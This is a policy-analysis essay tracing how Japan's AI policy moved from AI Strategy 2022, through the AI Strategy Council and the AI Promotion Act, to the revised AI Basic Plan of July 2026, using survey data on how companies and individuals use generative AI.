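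The communications ministry's white paper of July 2026 suggests that the gap between Japanese and American companies' use of generative AI has shrunk a great deal. In its chapter on companies, 総務省's *企業等におけるAI利用の進展* (2026), 86.4 per cent of Japanese respondents said their company used generative AI for at least one task, up from 55.2 per cent a year earlier. The American figure was 90.9 per cent. The survey left out people who did not know their company's policy on AI, but they were only 7.4 per cent of the Japanese sample, so excluding them makes little difference.

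The mix of companies matters more. Judging by the averages for large and small firms, about two-thirds of the respondents worked for large ones, although the great majority of Japanese companies are small or medium-sized. Only 58.1 per cent of respondents from smaller firms reported a policy of using generative AI, compared with 74.0 per cent of those from large ones. The figure for all Japanese companies is therefore probably well below 86 per cent.

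A stricter question also gives a lower number. The analyst 入谷 (2026) reported in *「企業IT利活用動向調査2026」から見る日本企業のDX、AI活用、ランサムウェア被害の実態* that 36 per cent of the more than 1,100 companies surveyed in January 2026 were using AI at the level of their business.

Much of the use is clerical. In the white paper, about 71 per cent of respondents said their company used generative AI for minutes and emails, and about 42 per cent said it did so for manufacturing or production. At most 12 per cent said their company had rebuilt the process around AI in any one kind of work. Factories may well use other kinds of AI that the survey missed. Still, generative AI has so far spread fastest in office work, while the drafters had hoped AI would bring the greatest gains in real-world industries.

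The data loop has not become widespread either. In a survey, 24.5 per cent of Japanese respondents said their companies had trained generative AI on company data or built a database for it to consult, compared with 57.2 per cent in the United States and 73.0 per cent in China. Connecting AI to company data is only one part of the loop, but a company that hasn't done it is unlikely to have the other parts.

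Individual use has risen even faster. 総務省's *個人におけるAI利用* (2026), the white paper's chapter on individuals, reports that 58.8 per cent of people have used generative AI, up from 26.7 per cent a year earlier. Part of that rise comes from the survey's addition of people aged 15 to 19, 91.7 per cent of whom had used it. The headline figure gives them the same weight as each ten-year age group. Among people aged 20 to 69, the figure was 52.2 per cent, still nearly double the previous year's.

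A June 2026 draft of the next national AI plan, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), gave a gloomier account, stating that Japan's gap with other countries in AI use and private investment had widened by 2025. On use, it may differ from the white paper mainly in timing. In the white paper's surveys, the gap between Japanese and American individuals grew from 37 percentage points in fiscal 2023 to 42 in fiscal 2024. It then fell to about 22 in fiscal 2025, excluding teenagers.

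The June 2026 draft describes GENAI, a government generative AI service provided for 180,000 ministry employees. It gives officials a general tool for ordinary work, which is much closer to what Part III recommended than the three measures of April 2022 were. But the 180,000 figure counts employees with access, and the draft has no figures for how many use the service regularly or how much time it saves.

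## What did generative AI change, and what replaced the strategy?

The main text of AI Strategy 2022 does not use the terms "generative AI" or "large language model", and the strategy sets no target for computing power. The accompanying list of measures includes the communications ministry's work on Japanese datasets and language models, so officials knew about the technology but treated it as one ministry's research project.

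Large models already existed when the strategy came out in 2022. The Cabinet Office's *AIを巡る主な論点* (2023) charts model sizes in parameters, the values that a model learns in training. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion. The models from two Japanese companies on the chart, ABEJA and rinna, had 13 billion and 1.3 billion. Few people outside the field had reason to care about that gap until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

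### Spring 2023

The ruling Liberal Democratic Party responded before the government did. It formed an AI project team in February 2023, and in April the team published a white paper calling for a new national strategy. The team wanted to keep the 2022 strategy's training measures, which suggests it thought the old strategy was incomplete rather than wrong.

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced the AI Strategy Council on 9 May, at a meeting with six young AI business leaders. According to Jiji Press's *Japan Govt to Set Up Strategic Conference on AI* (2023), he told them that a big issue was whether the government could keep up with the field's speed. The council met for forty minutes two days later. Yutaka Matsuo, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired it, and the other seven members were academics, executives and a lawyer. Hiroaki Kitano was the only member who had belonged to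 the five-member group that drafted the 2022 strategy.

The discussion had moved a long way by the council's first meeting, where several members worried about who makes the AI that Japan uses. The minutes, the Cabinet Office's *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), do not name the speakers. One member argued that Japan should build at least one model the size of GPT-3, because people who could only observe foreign systems from outside would write poor safety rules for them. Another suggested that Japan was growing poorer as it digitised, citing a trade deficit of 4.7 trillion yen in information services and forecasts that cloud services alone would bring a deficit of nearly 10 trillion yen by 2030.

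Generative AI called into question the 2022 strategy's advice that companies could buy AI instead of building it. The trade argument against buying foreign software is weaker than it sounds, because a company may earn back more than it spends. The concern about depending on foreign suppliers is harder to answer and has shaped Japanese policy since.

One member also doubted that the state could plan in this field at all. A ministry would need a year or two to draw up a project, win a budget and start development, and by then the technology would look completely different. The same objection applies to AI Strategy 2022.

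### The paper of 26 May 2023

The AI Strategy Council finished its first paper, *AI に関する暫定的な論点整理* (2023), fifteen days after that meeting. Japan was chairing the G7 that year, which was one reason to hurry. The G7's leaders had just agreed in Hiroshima to start ministerial talks on generative AI, known as the Hiroshima AI Process.

The council listed seven risks:

- leaks of confidential information and misuse of personal data;
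- easier and more sophisticated crime;
- disinformation that destabilises society;
- more sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harm to education, for example when pupils use AI for homework;
- copyright infringement;
- job losses.

This list was much broader than AI Strategy 2022, which had concentrated on explainable AI and cyber defence. The change is clearest on jobs. The 2022 strategy aimed to stop people thinking of AI as a replacement for workers. A year later, the council wrote that generative AI might put people out of work even in writing, image-making and the professions. Fairness, which critics had found missing from the 2022 draft, still got little more than a sentence, in the passage on disinformation.

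ChatGPT made these risks urgent, but few of them were new to the government. The council acknowledged that the panel behind the 2019 principles had already discussed plausible falsehoods, fraud with synthetic voices and images, and the gap between people who can and can't use AI.

The council proposed mild remedies. It wanted developers and service providers to assess their own risks and follow existing laws and guidelines, and the government to consider new measures only where these fell short. Officials were to start on copyright by carefully explaining the current law. They were also to collect research on jobs and consider retraining. The council counted failure to use generative AI as a risk too, because Japan's productivity could fall behind and foreign companies could cut off supply.

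The council stayed closer to the old strategy on the use of AI. It wanted ministries to take the lead, and several were already running trials with public information. It also hoped that Japan could lead in combining AI with manufacturing, food culture and basic science, and in using AI to deal with disasters, all of which echo the 2022 strategy. Some of its optimism had little evidence behind it. The members repeated the opinion that writing good prompts suits Japanese people, and they described the cartoon robots Doraemon and Astro Boy as a national asset.

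In their May 2023 paper, this council's members named the 2022 strategy and the 2019 principles, and wrote that they were setting out the new risks and issues while keeping the existing basic strategy and ideas. That is hard to reconcile with the common statement that the council superseded AI Strategy 2022. The members were outside experts advising officials, and they could neither repeal nor renew a decision by ministers. Their statement is good evidence of what they meant to do at the time, but much weaker evidence of how long the old strategy kept its influence.

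### Computing power and Japanese models

The biggest change from the 2022 strategy was in AI development. The council wrote that the most important support the government could give developers was computing power and data. It found that Japan's supply of computing power fell far short of demand and said electricity would be the next problem. It said national research institutes should build up Japanese-language data, and public bodies should open their data to Japanese developers. Companies should build the models themselves, the council said, so that the state did not slow them down.

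On computing power, the council backed a policy that the economy ministry was already carrying out. In a written statement for the council's first meeting, the economy minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, promised to use the previous year's supplementary budget to expand ABCI, a supercomputer at a state research institute, and to help private companies buy more computing capacity. The ministry later added GENIAC, a project that gives developers computing power, helps them with data and connects them with each other.

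A year later, at their meeting of 22 May 2024, the council's members were pleased. One said that the chip maker Nvidia now gave Japan priority because Japanese customers bought so much. Hideki Murai, the deputy chief cabinet secretary who led the government's AI team, was more cautious. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *第9回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2024), he recalled Matsuo's estimate that Japan had been losing by 20 to 80 and was now losing by 30 to 70. But he still thought Japan's capacity to develop AI was insufficient, noting that OpenAI had announced a video generator in February and a fast voice model in May.

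By 2026 the sums were much larger. On 30 June the economy ministry chose a group of companies including SoftBank to build a Japanese foundation model, a large general model that others can adapt. *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI* (Chen, 2026) puts the support at up to 1 trillion yen over five years, with 387.3 billion yen in fiscal 2026 and later payments tied to progress. The companies are working through a consortium called Noetra, according to CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026). The government also wants 10 million AI-equipped robots in use by 2040.

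The 2022 strategy had no fund of its own, so this changes how Japan makes AI policy. It also risks a lot of money on one group of companies. The staged payments limit the loss if the model falls behind, but only if the government is willing to stop paying. The member who warned in 2023 about slow state projects would probably have doubts about a five-year plan.

### From yearly strategies to a law

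At the council's first meeting, Kishida asked for its conclusions to go into the government's existing policy documents, including the yearly Integrated Innovation Strategy. The government therefore set out AI policy in the AI sections of that document instead of issuing an "AI Strategy 2023". In February 2024, the government created the AI Safety Institute, which works on ways to test whether AI systems are safe. The government issued new voluntary guidelines for companies in April, and the council reviewed the draft AI section of the 2024 Integrated Innovation Strategy at its May meeting.

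The debate on binding rules began at the same May meeting. Officials proposed relying on voluntary rules as far as possible while considering legal regulation for high-risk AI. The members agreed, although one noted that nobody had yet defined "high-risk". A study group on AI rules took up the question that summer. It published an interim report in February 2025, and the government based a bill on it.

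The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it was fully in force by 1 September. It created a headquarters for AI policy and required the government to draw up a national plan. It also let the state investigate when AI harms people's rights and then give companies guidance and advice, but it contained no penalties.

One council member saw this as an advantage, arguing in the Cabinet Office's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025) that authorities with strong powers often hesitate to use them in unclear cases, whereas a law without penalties would let officials raise problems early and companies answer without fear. That may work with companies that care about their reputation in Japan. The argument is less convincing for a foreign developer with no office there, which can ignore advice with few consequences.

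On 11 November 2026, a Cabinet Office working group discussed a draft that would require companies whose AI exceeds a certain level of performance to take safety measures, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). Under the draft, the state could demand reports, make recommendations and issue orders backed by penalties. If adopted, it would move Japan far from the voluntary approach of 2022.

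### The AI Basic Plan and its revision

Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba asked for the plan within days of the law's passage and wanted it by winter. He asked that it show clearly how life would change, especially outside the big cities, and include measures for "physical AI", meaning AI that controls robots and machines. Officials described the AI section of that year's Integrated Innovation Strategy as groundwork for the plan.

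The Cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025, more than two and a half years after the ruling party's team had called for a new national strategy. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025) reported the plan's warning that Japan lagged behind even smaller economies in AI development and that the gap was growing every year. In response, the government hoped to use Japan's high-quality data to build "trustworthy AI". According to a summary by the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, the plan also aimed to reduce the digital trade deficit and prioritized physical AI and AI for scientific research.

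The plan lasted less than seven months. In June 2026 the government, concerned about AI-assisted cyberattacks, published a draft revision. Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) linked this concern to advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The Cabinet adopted the revised plan on 14 July, as MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026) confirms.

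The new plan centres on agentic AI, which plans and carries out tasks and checks the results itself. In the Cabinet Office's *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), the government asks every organisation to redesign its work around such systems. It puts its hopes in two kinds of AI:

- **vertical AI**, built for one field, such as shipbuilding or nursing care, from the data and experience of people who work in it;
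- **physical AI**, which would then use those data to act through machines.

The government also wants "AI sovereignty", by which it means enough control over chips, data and software that no single country or company could cut Japan off. The June draft called for more autonomy in computing power, data platforms and applications for sensitive fields such as defence. The final version, in July, added models to the list.

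### How the plan compares with the 2022 strategy

| | AI Strategy 2022 | AI Basic Plan, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Decision by a committee of ministers | Cabinet decision under the AI Promotion Act |
| Leadership | Committee under the chief cabinet secretary | Headquarters under the prime minister, with every minister |
| Japanese models | A single ministry's measure | Part of AI sovereignty |
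| Physical AI | General preference for real-world industries | One of two main priorities |
| Disasters | A separate objective and a whole part of the text | One use among many |
| Government use | Advice to buy general-purpose products | A common service for 180,000 officials |

The legal basis matters mostly because it obliges the government to have a plan, whereas a minister could let AI Strategy 2022 fade without telling anyone. The government has also committed itself to revising the plan every year in principle. The June draft lists the responsible ministries next to each measure, which the main text of the 2022 strategy hardly did. But the draft has almost no numerical targets. The government promises "appropriate benchmarks" without specifying any, so in this respect the plan may be as hard to check as Parts II and III of the old strategy.

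The two documents are more alike on industry than their wording suggests. The later case for physical AI is essentially the 2022 case for real-world industries, and the 2022 data loop reappears as a virtuous cycle between deployment and data.

Of the 2022 strategy's priorities, disasters lost the most prominence. The June draft includes disaster work in its lists of uses and promotes "Geo AI", which applies AI to geographical data, but mentions neither digital twins nor pandemics. Its detailed crisis measures now deal with cyberattacks. They include Project YATA-Shield, a programme for infrastructure operators and government systems, and more staff for the AI Safety Institute. Japan's earthquake risk has not fallen since 2022, so this reflects a change in the government's concerns, and perhaps the fact that other plans cover disasters.

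In May 2025 the Digital Agency gave all its staff access to generative AI, with plans to extend it to other ministries. Officials across government now have a service called GENAI, which is meant to let them choose between models so that the government doesn't depend on one supplier. Under the June draft, the government would add AI agents and publish the software as open source so that local governments could use it.

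### Was AI Strategy 2022 "superseded"?

AI Strategy 2022 did not cover generative models in its main text, so within seven months the release of ChatGPT had left it out of date on models, computing power and several major risks. Ministries continued with its training targets and earthquake plans, which did not depend on which kind of AI was popular.

Replacing the strategy in practice took longer. In April 2023 the Cabinet Office was still reporting progress against its goals, and a month later the new council said it was keeping the strategy. By May 2024 the council was discussing "AI strategy" as its own work, and Murai told the members that each of them was a parent of it. Kitano was absent, so the attendance list included nobody from the 2022 drafting group. The change happened at some point between May 2023 and May 2024, as new decisions went through the council and the yearly innovation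 strategies.

"Superseded in 2023" is wrong if it means that AI Strategy 2022 was legally replaced. No statutory plan existed to take its place until December 2025, and no document appears to have repealed or expressly replaced it. The June 2026 draft describes the December plan as Japan's first AI Basic Plan and never names the 2022 strategy, even in its section on coordination with other national plans. A formal repeal was hardly necessary, because the strategy had never bound anyone outside government. Old strategies can also stay in use for years, as the education ministry's reliance on the 2019 strategy shows.

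The 2019 principles have lasted better than any of the strategies built on them. The July 2026 plan still cites them as the goal of its policy on innovation and risk, although the June draft also directed officials to examine what form the principles should take in a society built around AI.
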